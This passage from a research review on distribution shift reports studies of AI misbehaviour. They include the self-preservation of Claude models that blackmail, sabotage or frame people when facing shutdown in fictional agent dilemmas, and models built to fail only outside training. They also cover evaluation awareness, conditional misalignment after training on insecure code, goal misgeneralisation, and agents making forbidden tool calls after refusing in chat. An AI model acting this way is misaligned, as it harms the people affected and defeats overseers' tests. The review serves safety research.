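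With eight benchmarks, even the difference between these two correlations could be chance, so we can't conclude that wording matters for supervised training and not for reinforcement learning, although that would fit the sandbox agents that went by a tool's name after supervised training. Some benchmarks also had less room to improve, such as LongReason, where the model already scored 85.3% before any of this training. Because the researchers designed every synthetic task to share a method with its target, these results can't show what happens when the wording is similar but the method is different.

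### A clear trend on exam questions

The clustering experiment by Chen and colleagues shows the clearest relationship between distance and transfer. They trained models on 2,000 problems from the centre of one cluster, sorted the remaining problems by their embeddings' distance from that centre, and drew five test groups of 80 problems each. The table shows the change in accuracy after reinforcement learning, in percentage points.

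| Model | Closest | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| 7B | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

The gain shrinks at every step in both models. If distance had no effect, the chance of five groups falling in exactly this order would be 1 in 120 for a single model. The two models answered the same problems, so their results aren't fully independent, but the trend is unlikely to be due to chance.

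The evidence that training made the models worse on the farthest problems is weaker. In a group of 80, each problem counts for 1.25 points, so the 7B model's drop in score amounts to two problems. The distances may also reflect a change of subject. Most problems were mathematical, but one of the four sources was a set of healthcare exam questions, which would tend to lie far from a cluster of maths problems.

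These models answered single questions and took no actions. That may be why embedding distance worked so well, since the text of an exam question contains the whole task.

### "Seen" and "unseen" tasks that read alike

ALFWorld labels its test tasks "seen" or "unseen", and many researchers use the unseen ones to test generalisation. Krishnan (2025), in *A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents*, checked how different the two groups are by embedding 506 instructions, about half from each group. The average cosine similarity was 0.3227 between instructions from the same group and 0.3186 between instructions from different groups.

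Cohen's d, which expresses such a difference in standard deviations, was 0.026 here. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect. If the similarities follow a bell curve, a random pair from the same group is more alike than a random mixed pair only about 50.7% of the time. An alarm based on the average similarity of instructions would receive almost no signal when an agent moved from seen to unseen tasks.

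This average can miss differences between the groups. With cosine similarity as its kernel, MMD detects only a shift in the average embedding, and MMD² here is about 0.008. A domain classifier might still separate the groups by the objects they mention.

Krishnan also tested whether a program could find useful examples for an agent in a memory of 78 past trajectories. For a request to clean a salt shaker and put it in a drawer, a useful example might be a trajectory in which an agent cleaned an apple and put it in a cabinet. The test used 18 seen requests and 18 unseen ones about objects not in the memory. The score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a method ranks useful trajectories ahead of the others.

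All six search methods did worse on the unseen requests. The score for BM25, a standard word-matching method, fell from 0.815 to 0.469, a relative drop of 42.5%. The score for searching embeddings of the actions alone fell from 0.756 to 0.488. The smallest drop, from 0.754 to 0.671, was for searching embeddings of summaries in which GPT-5 had replaced object names with general terms, such as "heat item".

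A shift that barely changes average similarity can therefore make an agent's memory search worse, though some of the drop has other causes. Krishnan notes that the memory held fewer relevant trajectories for the unseen requests, which makes them harder for any method. GPT-5 judged which trajectories were relevant, and its agreement with human judgements on a sample was poor. The test measured only the search, not whether an agent then completed its task.

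ALFWorld's unseen tasks don't seem very different from its training tasks for agents that train directly in it. Liu and colleagues found that training raised their models' scores on the benchmark's out-of-domain split by 47 and 61 points.

### Similarity groups among tool-using agents

In *CrossEnv*, Yu, Lan and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing whether the wording of instructions predicts transfer for agents. They trained Qwen3 models on 2,954 generated tasks, many of which involve several services. One task is to reserve a restaurant that suits a flight's arrival time and a hotel's location. They tested the models on four outside benchmarks and sorted each benchmark's tasks into four groups by how closely their instructions resembled the training instructions. They took the idea from EnvScaler, an earlier system that generates environments for training agents.

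On average, the 4B and 8B models improved even in the least similar group of every benchmark, and greater similarity didn't consistently bring larger gains. An operator who used instruction similarity to decide where to deploy these agents would have ruled out tasks on which training had helped.

But these groups are probably too small to reveal a moderate trend. The published scores suggest that the VitaBench test had 100 tasks, or about 25 per group if the groups were equal. The 8B model's success rate on those tasks rose from 7% to 14%, an average gain of 7 percentage points. With one attempt per task, the margin of error for a single group's gain would be about plus or minus 17 points, more than twice the average gain.

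Whether environments had appeared together in training did predict the size of the gains. Yu and colleagues tested combinations of environments seen in training and new combinations of the same environments. Success rose by 28 points on the familiar combinations and 16 points on the new ones for the 8B model, by 30 and 24 points for the 4B model, and by 6.7 and 5.3 points for the 1.7B model. The new combinations may simply have been harder, but gains were smaller on them for all three model sizes. An operator can check whether a combination is new by comparing lists of services, without embeddings.

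### Matching the measure to the task

These results suggest that similarity measures predict transfer better when they capture what a task requires. Embedding distance predicted gains on exam questions, where the text is the whole task. Instruction similarity did not reliably predict gains for tool-using agents, and it barely distinguished ALFWorld's two groups. Trajectory similarity predicted reward only when the agent's method still worked on longer inputs. None of the agent studies tested an actual warning by setting a threshold in advance and then counting false alarms and missed failures.

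The two properties that Liu and colleagues propose couldn't trigger a warning about a particular test environment either. They describe only the training environment, so the forecast is the same for every test environment. Xi and colleagues attribute one large loss to a difference in interfaces, because BabyAI gives the agent a list of valid actions that it doesn't get elsewhere. The two explanations are compatible, since a developer could use Liu's properties to choose a training environment and interface differences to predict where the resulting agent will fail.

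The two studies seem to disagree about how ALFWorld training affects an agent's WebShop score. Xi and colleagues found gains of about 6 points, while Liu and colleagues found losses of 8 and 19. But the studies used different ALFWorld interfaces. Liu and colleagues' prompt lists every valid action, while in the other version the agent has to work out which actions are valid. If agents come to depend on such lists, this could explain some of the loss that Liu and colleagues attribute to ALFWorld's short states. The published results can't settle whether it does, because the base models and their preparation also differed. Researchers could test this explanation in both ALFWorld and BabyAI by hiding the list during training and adding neutral text to keep the states the same length.

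## Models built to fail on tasks that look almost the same

Researchers in the transfer experiments trained agents and then tried to explain any failures. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) instead chose a failure in advance and built language models to show it. Their training and test prompts contain the same questions and differ by one letter, yet training reduces accuracy on the test prompts to zero.

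### Two behaviours in one model

The questions come from ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Each prompt begins with the line "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", and the same questions appear under both labels. The researchers defined two conditional policies, named Alice and Bob. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the reverse. Each response starts with the name of the policy the model is following, as in "I am Alice, the answer is [B]", and [0] stands for a refusal.

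The experiment has two stages:

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** Each of 375 questions yields four transcripts, one for each combination of policy and label. From these 1,500 transcripts, a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model learns to respond as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.
2. **Reinforcement learning.** The model trains on 480 prompts, all with label A. It earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, whichever name it uses.

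By the end of the second stage, the model responded as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on new questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell from 0.40 to 0 under label B. Training under label B had the opposite effect. The model could still answer, since its accuracy under label A was close to the original Gemma model's 0.65 on the same kind of question.

Accuracy under label A did not double along with the share of Alice responses, because Barzdukas and colleagues measured accuracy at temperature zero, where the model always produces its most probable next word. A model that is only slightly more likely to respond as Alice on some question then does so every time. In preliminary runs with random sampling, accuracy doubled from 0.30 to 0.60.

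### Why training selects one behaviour

To explain this result, the researchers analyse a simplified model that mixes N fixed policies:

π_w(y|x) = Σ_i w_i π_i(y|x), with w_i = e^(η_i) / Σ_j e^(η_j).

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and w_i is the probability of following policy i. Training adjusts only the numbers η_i. If r_i is policy i's average reward on the training tasks, the whole mixture earns R̄ = Σ_i w_i r_i. Training by gradient ascent on R̄ changes each η_i at the rate

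dη_i/dt = w_i (r_i − R̄),

so η_i rises for policies that earn more than the mixture's average and falls for those that earn less. Barzdukas and colleagues prove two results for the case where the policies' rewards aren't all equal:

- The weight of every policy that earns less than the highest training reward tends to zero.
- If two policies tie for the highest reward and one starts with more weight, the ratio of its weight to the other's keeps growing.

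Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and training uses only label A, where Alice earns 0.63 and Bob earns 0, so the mixture's average is 0.315. Alice's η initially rises at a rate of 0.5 × (0.63 − 0.315), or about 0.16, and Bob's falls at the same rate. Solving the equations gives the following results, with time in arbitrary units.

| Training time | Weight on Alice | Accuracy under A | Accuracy under B |
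|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 31.5% | 31.5% |
| 11 | 90% | 57% | 6% |
| 86 | 99% | 62% | 0.6% |

Bob's good answers under label B have no influence, because r_i depends only on the training tasks. The same is true of the label B answers of any policy that would do well under both labels. A third policy, Carol, that answers correctly under both would earn the same reward in training as Alice. If Alice started with a weight of 40% and Carol with 10%, Alice's lead would grow from its initial ratio of 4 to 1, even though Carol is at least as good on every task.

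The simplified model leaves out one thing that happens in real training, which can change the policies themselves as well as their weights.

### Other models, six task groups and dated tasks

Barzdukas and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models and other ways of failing. In the "wrong letter" version, the policies give the letter after the correct one instead of refusing. In the "no labels" version, the two groups are different sets of questions, ARC-Easy and a reading-comprehension test, and the prompts have no labels. In the "reasoning language" version, one policy reasons in English and the other in Chinese, and neither gives a name. The table shows accuracy before and after reinforcement learning on one group.

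| Version | Group used in training | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 38% → 79% | 39% → 0% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 31% → 65% | 35% → 0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 46% → 92% | 44% → 0% |
| Wrong letter | 40% → 65% | 40% → 15% |
| No labels | 17% → 34% | 37% → 0% |
| Reasoning language | 38% → 87% | 55% → 11% |

In the last version, the reward depended only on the final answer and training used only label B. Even so, under label A, the share of responses with Chinese reasoning rose from 40% to 95%.

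A larger version has six labels and twenty policies. Each policy answers under three labels and refuses under the other three. After reinforcement learning on three labels, the model answered only under those three. The researchers had in mind a hypothetical model that behaves well on tasks it recognises as training and pursues other aims elsewhere. More training could make such a model better at telling training tasks from other tasks.

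Another version uses years as labels, with policies that answer questions up to a cutoff year and refuse later ones. Developers might regularly retrain on recent tasks to cope with changes over time. In this experiment, each round of retraining fixed performance on the year it used, but accuracy on the latest year stayed at zero. This was almost guaranteed, because none of the starting policies answered questions from that year.

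The dated version also fits the second part of the proposition. Training on 2025 questions rewards the policies with 2025 and 2026 cutoffs equally, but the supervised stage included three times as many transcripts for the 2025-cutoff policy. After the 2025 round, the model followed that policy 81% of the time, at least four times as often as the 2026-cutoff policy.

### What the warnings would detect

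Suppose an operator has trained the model under label A and plans to use it under label B. The questions are the same, so any distance computed on them alone is zero. Including the label hardly changes the overlap in wording. If a two-word label precedes a 30-word question, 29 of the 31 pairs of adjacent words in the test prompt (94%) also occur in the training prompt.

A domain classifier that sees the label can separate the two groups perfectly, but it could do so even if the label were harmless. The original Gemma model had never learned to treat the two labels differently, so it would presumably do about as well under either. The classifier would raise the same alarm for this model as for the model built to fail, though only the second alarm would be correct. Changing the features or the threshold can't solve this, because both models face the same tasks.

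A small shift can therefore do more harm than a large one. Here, changing one letter reduced the model's accuracy to zero, whereas the reinforcement-trained agent in the sandbox built by Lv and colleagues did almost as well when all the sandbox's places and tools were replaced with medical ones. The correct answers are the same under both labels, so the harm comes from what the model learned to do when it sees the label. In the shop with reversed buttons, by contrast, the correct answers changed, and the unknown term λ contained the whole loss.

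Checks on the model's outputs would do better in some versions. Comparing the probabilities of its answers, as the best method in *Failing Loudly* did for images, would detect a sudden change from almost no refusals to only refusals. The same check could miss the wrong-letter version, because if the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters, the model still chooses each letter about equally often. Measuring disagreement between models probably wouldn't help either, since several models trained this way would make the same mistakes.

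A few tasks with known answers are enough to detect the failure. If accuracy under label B were still 63%, the chance of ten wrong answers or refusals in a row would be about 1 in 20,000. An operator can therefore learn more by trying the model on ten of the new tasks and checking the results than from any of the distances.

Barzdukas and colleagues caution that their construction is deliberately simple and may not closely resemble natural failures. They built the failure into the model in the first stage, so their results show that a tiny shift can be very harmful but not how often this happens. They could replace the labels, the names and the refusals one at a time, but found it hard to replace them all at once. The models answer single questions, so the experiments don't cover errors that build up over an agent's many steps.

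### Skill without the intended goal

A model can learn a behaviour that fails outside training even when nobody meant to teach it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right. When they moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin. They call this goal misgeneralisation because the agent keeps its skills in the new levels but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

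The researchers chose where to put the coin, but they didn't choose which wrong goal the agent would learn. An agent that tries to get the coin and one that only tries to go right earn the same reward in every training level, just as Alice and Carol would. To find out more precisely what the agent had learned, the researchers let it walk through the wall at the end of the level. It reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right.

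The agent's value network had instead learned to give the highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. A run-time detector based on these values might therefore report nothing unusual while the agent runs past the coin.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish the wrong goal from a lack of skill by comparing how probable a trajectory τ is under two explanations. Its probability is p_agt(τ) if the policy is pursuing some reward and p_dev(τ) if it is following a fixed rule without a goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average. In a small grid, a policy that walked to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for one that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

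A simpler lesson for operators is to monitor the intended result. After the coin moves, the CoinRun agent would still finish a high share of levels but collect a smaller share of the coins.

### A few informative training levels

A small change in training can prevent this failure. When Langosco and colleagues randomized the coin's position in 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it much more reliably. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which also used CoinRun, spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with an agent that kept learning on the test levels, where it received no rewards.

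Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why the share of such levels matters. Suppose the total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1, and the two goals call for different behaviour in a fraction α of the training levels. An agent that pursues the wrong goal then loses at most α on average. If training stops within ε of the best possible average reward, it can produce such an agent when α is no larger than ε. For example, training that comes within 0.02 of the best average can still produce an agent with the wrong goal if only 1% of levels would expose it.

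The experiments used three simple mazes where a mouse looks for cheese or opens chests. In two of the mazes, an agent with ordinary training pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of the training levels distinguished that goal from the intended one. In the third, about 1% was enough.

These thresholds are another problem for distance-based warnings. The researchers tested only on levels that separate the goals. If the two kinds of level never overlap, the total variation between training and test is 1 − α, which is 0.99 when α is 1% and 0.90 when α is 10%. An alarm would go off in both cases, although the agent that looked for cheese failed in the first and did well in the second.

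Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training methods that favour levels with high regret, the gap between the best possible score and the agent's own. An agent with the wrong goal has high regret exactly where that goal conflicts with the intended one, so these methods select more of those levels. The researchers prove that an idealised version prevents goal misgeneralisation. In most tests, the practical versions needed fewer informative levels than ordinary training, but in the maze with chests, one did worse because it estimated the best possible score badly.

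An agent's training history may predict its behaviour better than the distance between its training and test tasks does. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, then trained most of them to reach a second target. They tested the agents in unfamiliar mazes by offering each a choice between two objects, using 276 different pairs. They scored each object for each agent and predicted that the agent would choose the higher-scoring object more often. This prediction was correct for about 90% of the pairs they had not used to set the scores.

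Goals from the first stage often persisted after the second, and the order of the stages could change the result. Brown and Young also built a model that predicts the agents' choices from their training history alone, which they report is accurate even for new types of training sequence. But their specific findings may not apply to other agents. Their agents tended to follow shape more than colour, whereas an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to find a yellow line favoured colour, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

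### Models that recognise a test

The label experiments work because the model itself detects the shift and responds to it. Released language models can often detect a different shift, between tests and real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model with this ability could treat a held-out benchmark as another test and behave as it did in training. Its good score would then give the operator no warning of a failure that occurs only in real use.

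Early evidence came from models that mentioned the possibility of a test in their written reasoning. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites two reports from 2025. Apollo Research found such remarks in up to a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs in tests for scheming. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures may understate models' ability to recognise tests, since a model can recognise one without writing that it has.

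Li and colleagues therefore asked models directly. They showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether it came from a benchmark or a production setting. A transcript's score was the share of answers that identified it as an evaluation. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial model families, the newest model had the highest AUROC.

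As with a domain classifier, some of this success may come from trivial cues. Only 24% of the evaluation transcripts showed agents at work, compared with 44% of the real ones. A model that used only this difference would have an AUROC of about 0.60. In a separate comparison of six models, the identity of the model that wrote a real-use transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. All six rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use.

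Whether a model identifies a test also depends on what it is asked. On two sets of work-like evaluation tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never identified a test when asked about the task's motivation, but usually did when asked about its origin. Simply asking about tests may prompt a model to look for signs it would otherwise ignore.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to separate evaluation prompts from real ones. In all six models tested, the probe reached an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

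Li and colleagues state that their questions and probe measure only whether models can recognise a test, not whether models behave differently when they do. They also cite experiments in which altering the internal signals associated with evaluation awareness changed safety-related behaviour, which suggests that some models do behave differently when they recognise a test.

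## Evidence from released models and public benchmarks

When a developer doesn't publish its training tasks, outsiders can't compute any of the distances described so far, but they can still test a released model for signs of what it trained on. They can compare its scores on old public tasks with its scores on tasks written after its training ended. They can also ask it about old tasks to see whether it knows the answers too well, or keep the tasks the same and change the harness.

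A lower score on fresh tasks isn't enough to show contamination, because the fresh tasks may be harder. Suppose a model solves 80% of the old tasks and 60% of the fresh ones, while an earlier model, whose training ended before either set existed, solves 50% and 45%. The earlier model's drop suggests that harder tasks account for about 5 points of the newer model's 20-point drop, and exposure to the old tasks for the other 15. This estimate assumes that the extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, which is doubtful when one model is much stronger.

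### Contamination and faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

From August 2024, developers widely used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks, to compare models. Each task comes from a real issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write a change that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI, which created this version of the benchmark, has stopped reporting scores on it. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two problems behind that decision, one that lowers scores and one that raises them.

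Faulty tests make scores too low. OpenAI took 138 tasks that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required one particular implementation. For example, one test imports a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior the description didn't specify. For example, one description covers a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

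The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because a model often failed them. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. A failure on one of these tasks is weak evidence of whether the model can handle unfamiliar code.

Contamination makes scores too high. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for contamination on every task. GPT-5 had the correct fix and 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized, while a second model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much of the answer. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. Gemini reproduced both from little more than the task's ID, and Claude reproduced a programmer's comment word for word.

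Knowledge of the original fix can help a model pass a faulty test that a good programmer would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests require a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that this parameter appeared around version 4.1 of the software. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the rise in the best published score over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Some of the 31 may have been lucky guesses. OpenAI didn't publish the number of contaminated tasks for each model or estimate how much contamination raises scores overall.

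A shift warning would stay silent here, since contamination makes the distance between training and test tasks smaller.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning found fewer and milder cases and no model recited a complete fix. It didn't publish the same models' scores on both benchmarks side by side, which a comparison of old and fresh tasks would need. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests, labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*. It made major changes to its harness for that benchmark in February 2026, so a difference between its earlier and later scores may not come from the models.

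### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 scores show how much a harness can matter. The benchmark is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, published two sets of scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* on the day the model launched in September 2026.

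The standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which shortens a long conversation so that the model can keep building on earlier work. The table shows Astra's scores on the same games at each reasoning-effort setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
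|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two best-known figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. The difference is 35.9 points when both harnesses use maximum effort. With the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra still beat its best result in the standard harness by 34 points.

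Comparing scores across the two harnesses can exaggerate the progress between models. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many press reports, including The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the standard harness, where Astra's best score was 62.7%.

In July, OpenAI had already described the likely cause in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about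 a sixth as much output. OpenAI changed both settings together and didn't publish a score for each alone.

According to OpenAI, its models train with their reasoning retained. The standard harness doesn't retain it, so that harness is a distribution shift for these models. The games are the same in both harnesses, so a distance computed from the games would be zero. An outsider could still detect the shift without any training tasks by comparing OpenAI's description of its training with the benchmark's description of its harness.

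The difference between the two scores shows that Astra is sensitive to the interface, but it doesn't prove overfitting. The standard harness removes useful information, and a person who forgot everything except a few notes after each move would also play worse. Astra may have lost points because it had less information, because it had little practice at keeping notes, or both. OpenAI could separate these causes by training a copy of the model in the standard harness. If the copy's score rose to nearly 99%, lack of practice would explain most of the loss. If it stayed near 63%, the missing information would be the more likely cause.

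Checking for overfitting to the games themselves would require equally hard new games, not a second harness. The 99.9% result also doesn't establish that Astra would cope with unfamiliar environments in general because, as ARC Prize notes, the games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals.

### From safe chat to unsafe actions

Safety training done in conversation can also fail to carry over when customers give the model tools. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes such a failure at Anthropic. Nearly all of the Claude 4 models' training against harmful behaviour took place in chats without tools. The researchers then tested the models as agents in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model reads company emails and learns that the man who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Across three kinds of dilemma (blackmail,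 sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time.

Kutasov and colleagues considered whether other training had encouraged this behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training. When they added tool descriptions to some of the chat environments, the models improved faster on the dilemmas, even though the tools were useless for the training tasks. The researchers describe the improvement as small but significant.

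They also gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of additional training. The table shows how often it then took the harmful option.

| Additional training | Amount of text, in tokens | Harmful option |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with harmless responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning in the responses | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
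| Chats advising users about the users' own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice chats resembled the test much less than the similar dilemmas did. They involved no tools, and the user, rather than the model, faced the dilemma. Yet training on them worked as well as training on the largest set of similar dilemmas, with about 1/28 of the text. A warning triggered when a chat-trained model starts using tools would have been correct for the original Claude Sonnet 4, but mostly unnecessary after the advice training.

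Training on tasks close to the test made the test less informative. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to those in a blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which never trained on those dilemmas. Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, and the scenarios are fictional, so a model that recognised the test might behave better than it would in real use.

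Other researchers report a similar gap between what models say and what they do. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compares a chatbot with an agent that has tools. The agent committed substantially more violations, even on prompts that the model refused as a chatbot. The prompts are worded the same in both conditions, so only a measure that includes the tool list could detect the shift.

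*Mind the GAP* (2026) looks for cases where a model refuses a request in its text but makes the forbidden tool call anyway. A monitor that read only the text would record these cases as refusals. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which a browser agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful behaviours, although the model refused the same requests in chat.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) shows that refusal in chat doesn't reliably carry over to tool calls. The benchmark uses 2,304 sets of three matched prompts and fixed rules for recognising 20 forbidden actions. Its main measure counts only the requests that a model refused in chat, because a model that refuses little in chat will also do many harmful things with tools, and that isn't a failure of transfer. For example, if a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests in chat, then carries out 20 of those 80 when it has tools,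 its rate of transfer failure is 20/80, or 25%, whatever it does with the other 20 requests.

### Harm close to the training data

Some misbehaviour appears when a prompt is more like the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure computer code and 80% harmless chat. They asked it questions unrelated to code, such as how to make money quickly, and it gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. When they told it to format its answers as Python code, the rate rose to 22.3%. With GPT-4.1, the rate rose from at most 2.1% to 31.2%.

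An alarm for unfamiliar prompts could miss this problem, since the code format makes the prompts more similar to some of the training data. An operator who knew about the insecure code could watch for prompts that resemble it, but an outsider wouldn't know what to look for.

Later training on harmless data can reduce such behaviour without removing it. In a separate experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o first on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 harmless chat examples. In the code format, 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without that format. They cite a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues that also found misbehaviour limited to certain contexts after safety training. Dubiński and colleagues' own tests used chat with coding cues, so the results don't show what an agent would do with tools.

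### Corecraft and gains on outside benchmarks

Training in one tool-using environment can also improve an agent in others. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained GLM 4.6, a 357-billion-parameter model, in Corecraft, a simulated customer-support department for a shop that sells computer parts. The environment has 23 tools and more than 2,500 records of customers, orders, products and other items. The researchers trained the model with GRPO for one pass through 1,000 tasks. Another language model judged each attempt against a list of criteria, and the reward was the share of criteria met.

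| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 150 new Corecraft tasks | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| τ²-Bench Retail, customer service | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon, long tasks in 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |
| BFCL Parallel, several tool calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| BFCL Simple, single tool calls | 91.5% | 93.5% |

The 150 Corecraft tasks that Mehta and colleagues call "held-out" are a held-in test, because they come from a random split of one environment. The four outside benchmarks do test transfer, and the average gain on them was 5.2 points, or 45% of the held-in gain. In experiments by Xi and colleagues with a seven-billion-parameter model, the figure was about 8%. Mehta and colleagues used GLM 4.6, which is about 50 times larger, and their outside benchmarks all involve tool calls like those in Corecraft, so several differences could explain the better transfer.

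Similarity to the training tasks doesn't clearly predict where the model improved most. It gained 7.4 points on τ²-Bench Retail, which, like the training tasks, is about customer service in a shop, and 6.8 points on Toolathlon, which includes work such as managing servers and grading assignments. However, the gain was 24% of the points still available on τ²-Bench Retail and 8% on Toolathlon.

The Toolathlon result is unlikely to be due to one lucky run, because the trained model solved 19 of the 108 tasks in all three runs, compared with 10 before training. Mehta and colleagues say gains were broadest in task categories structured like Corecraft's, but their table by category gives only the trained model's scores, so readers can't check where it improved.

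The researchers' explanation for the transfer is also untested. They credit Corecraft's realism, variety and expert-written criteria, but they trained only one model in one environment. To test this, they would have to train the same model in a version of Corecraft with, for example, artificial tasks or simpler criteria, and they leave that to future work. They all work at Surge AI, which makes Corecraft and benefits if it appears to teach general skills.

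A second report from Surge AI describes training a Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters on a different collection of office and technical tasks. Its score rose by 17.3 points on new tasks from that collection, 9.6 on Toolathlon, 5.3 on τ²-Bench and 3.5 on a newer version of BFCL. Surge AI says its training set doesn't overlap with any of the outside benchmarks, but it calls the collection "Enterprise Agents: Toolathlon", which suggests that it built the collection to resemble Toolathlon. If so, Toolathlon is a smaller shift from the training tasks than τ²-Bench or BFCL.

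The same report explains why a random split can hide overfitting. New tasks from the training environment share its tools, templates and scoring program, so an agent that has learned to exploit a quirk in any of these will still score well on the new tasks. Surge AI therefore recommends comparing the agent's gain in the training environment with its gain outside it.

### Which tasks to hold out

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) proposed that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more its held-out tasks should differ from its training tasks. The paper sorted 17 agent benchmarks by intended generality and checked whether each had a held-out set suited to that level.

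| What the agent should handle | What to hold out | Benchmarks that did so |
|---|---|---|
| One task under fixed conditions | New examples from the same distribution | 1 of 1 |
| One task under changing conditions | Examples from a shifted distribution | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in one domain, such as the web | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Tasks in any domain | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

Kapoor and colleagues found that only five of the 17 benchmarks had suitable held-out tasks, even counting those whose developers had only said they would add them later. Seven had no held-out tasks and no stated plan to add any.

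STeP once had the best score on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of real websites. To visit a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, STeP adds "/user/" and the user's name to the site's address. This works until the site changes the format of its addresses, which never happens in WebArena. STeP's 35.8% score was therefore a poor guide to how well it would work on live sites.

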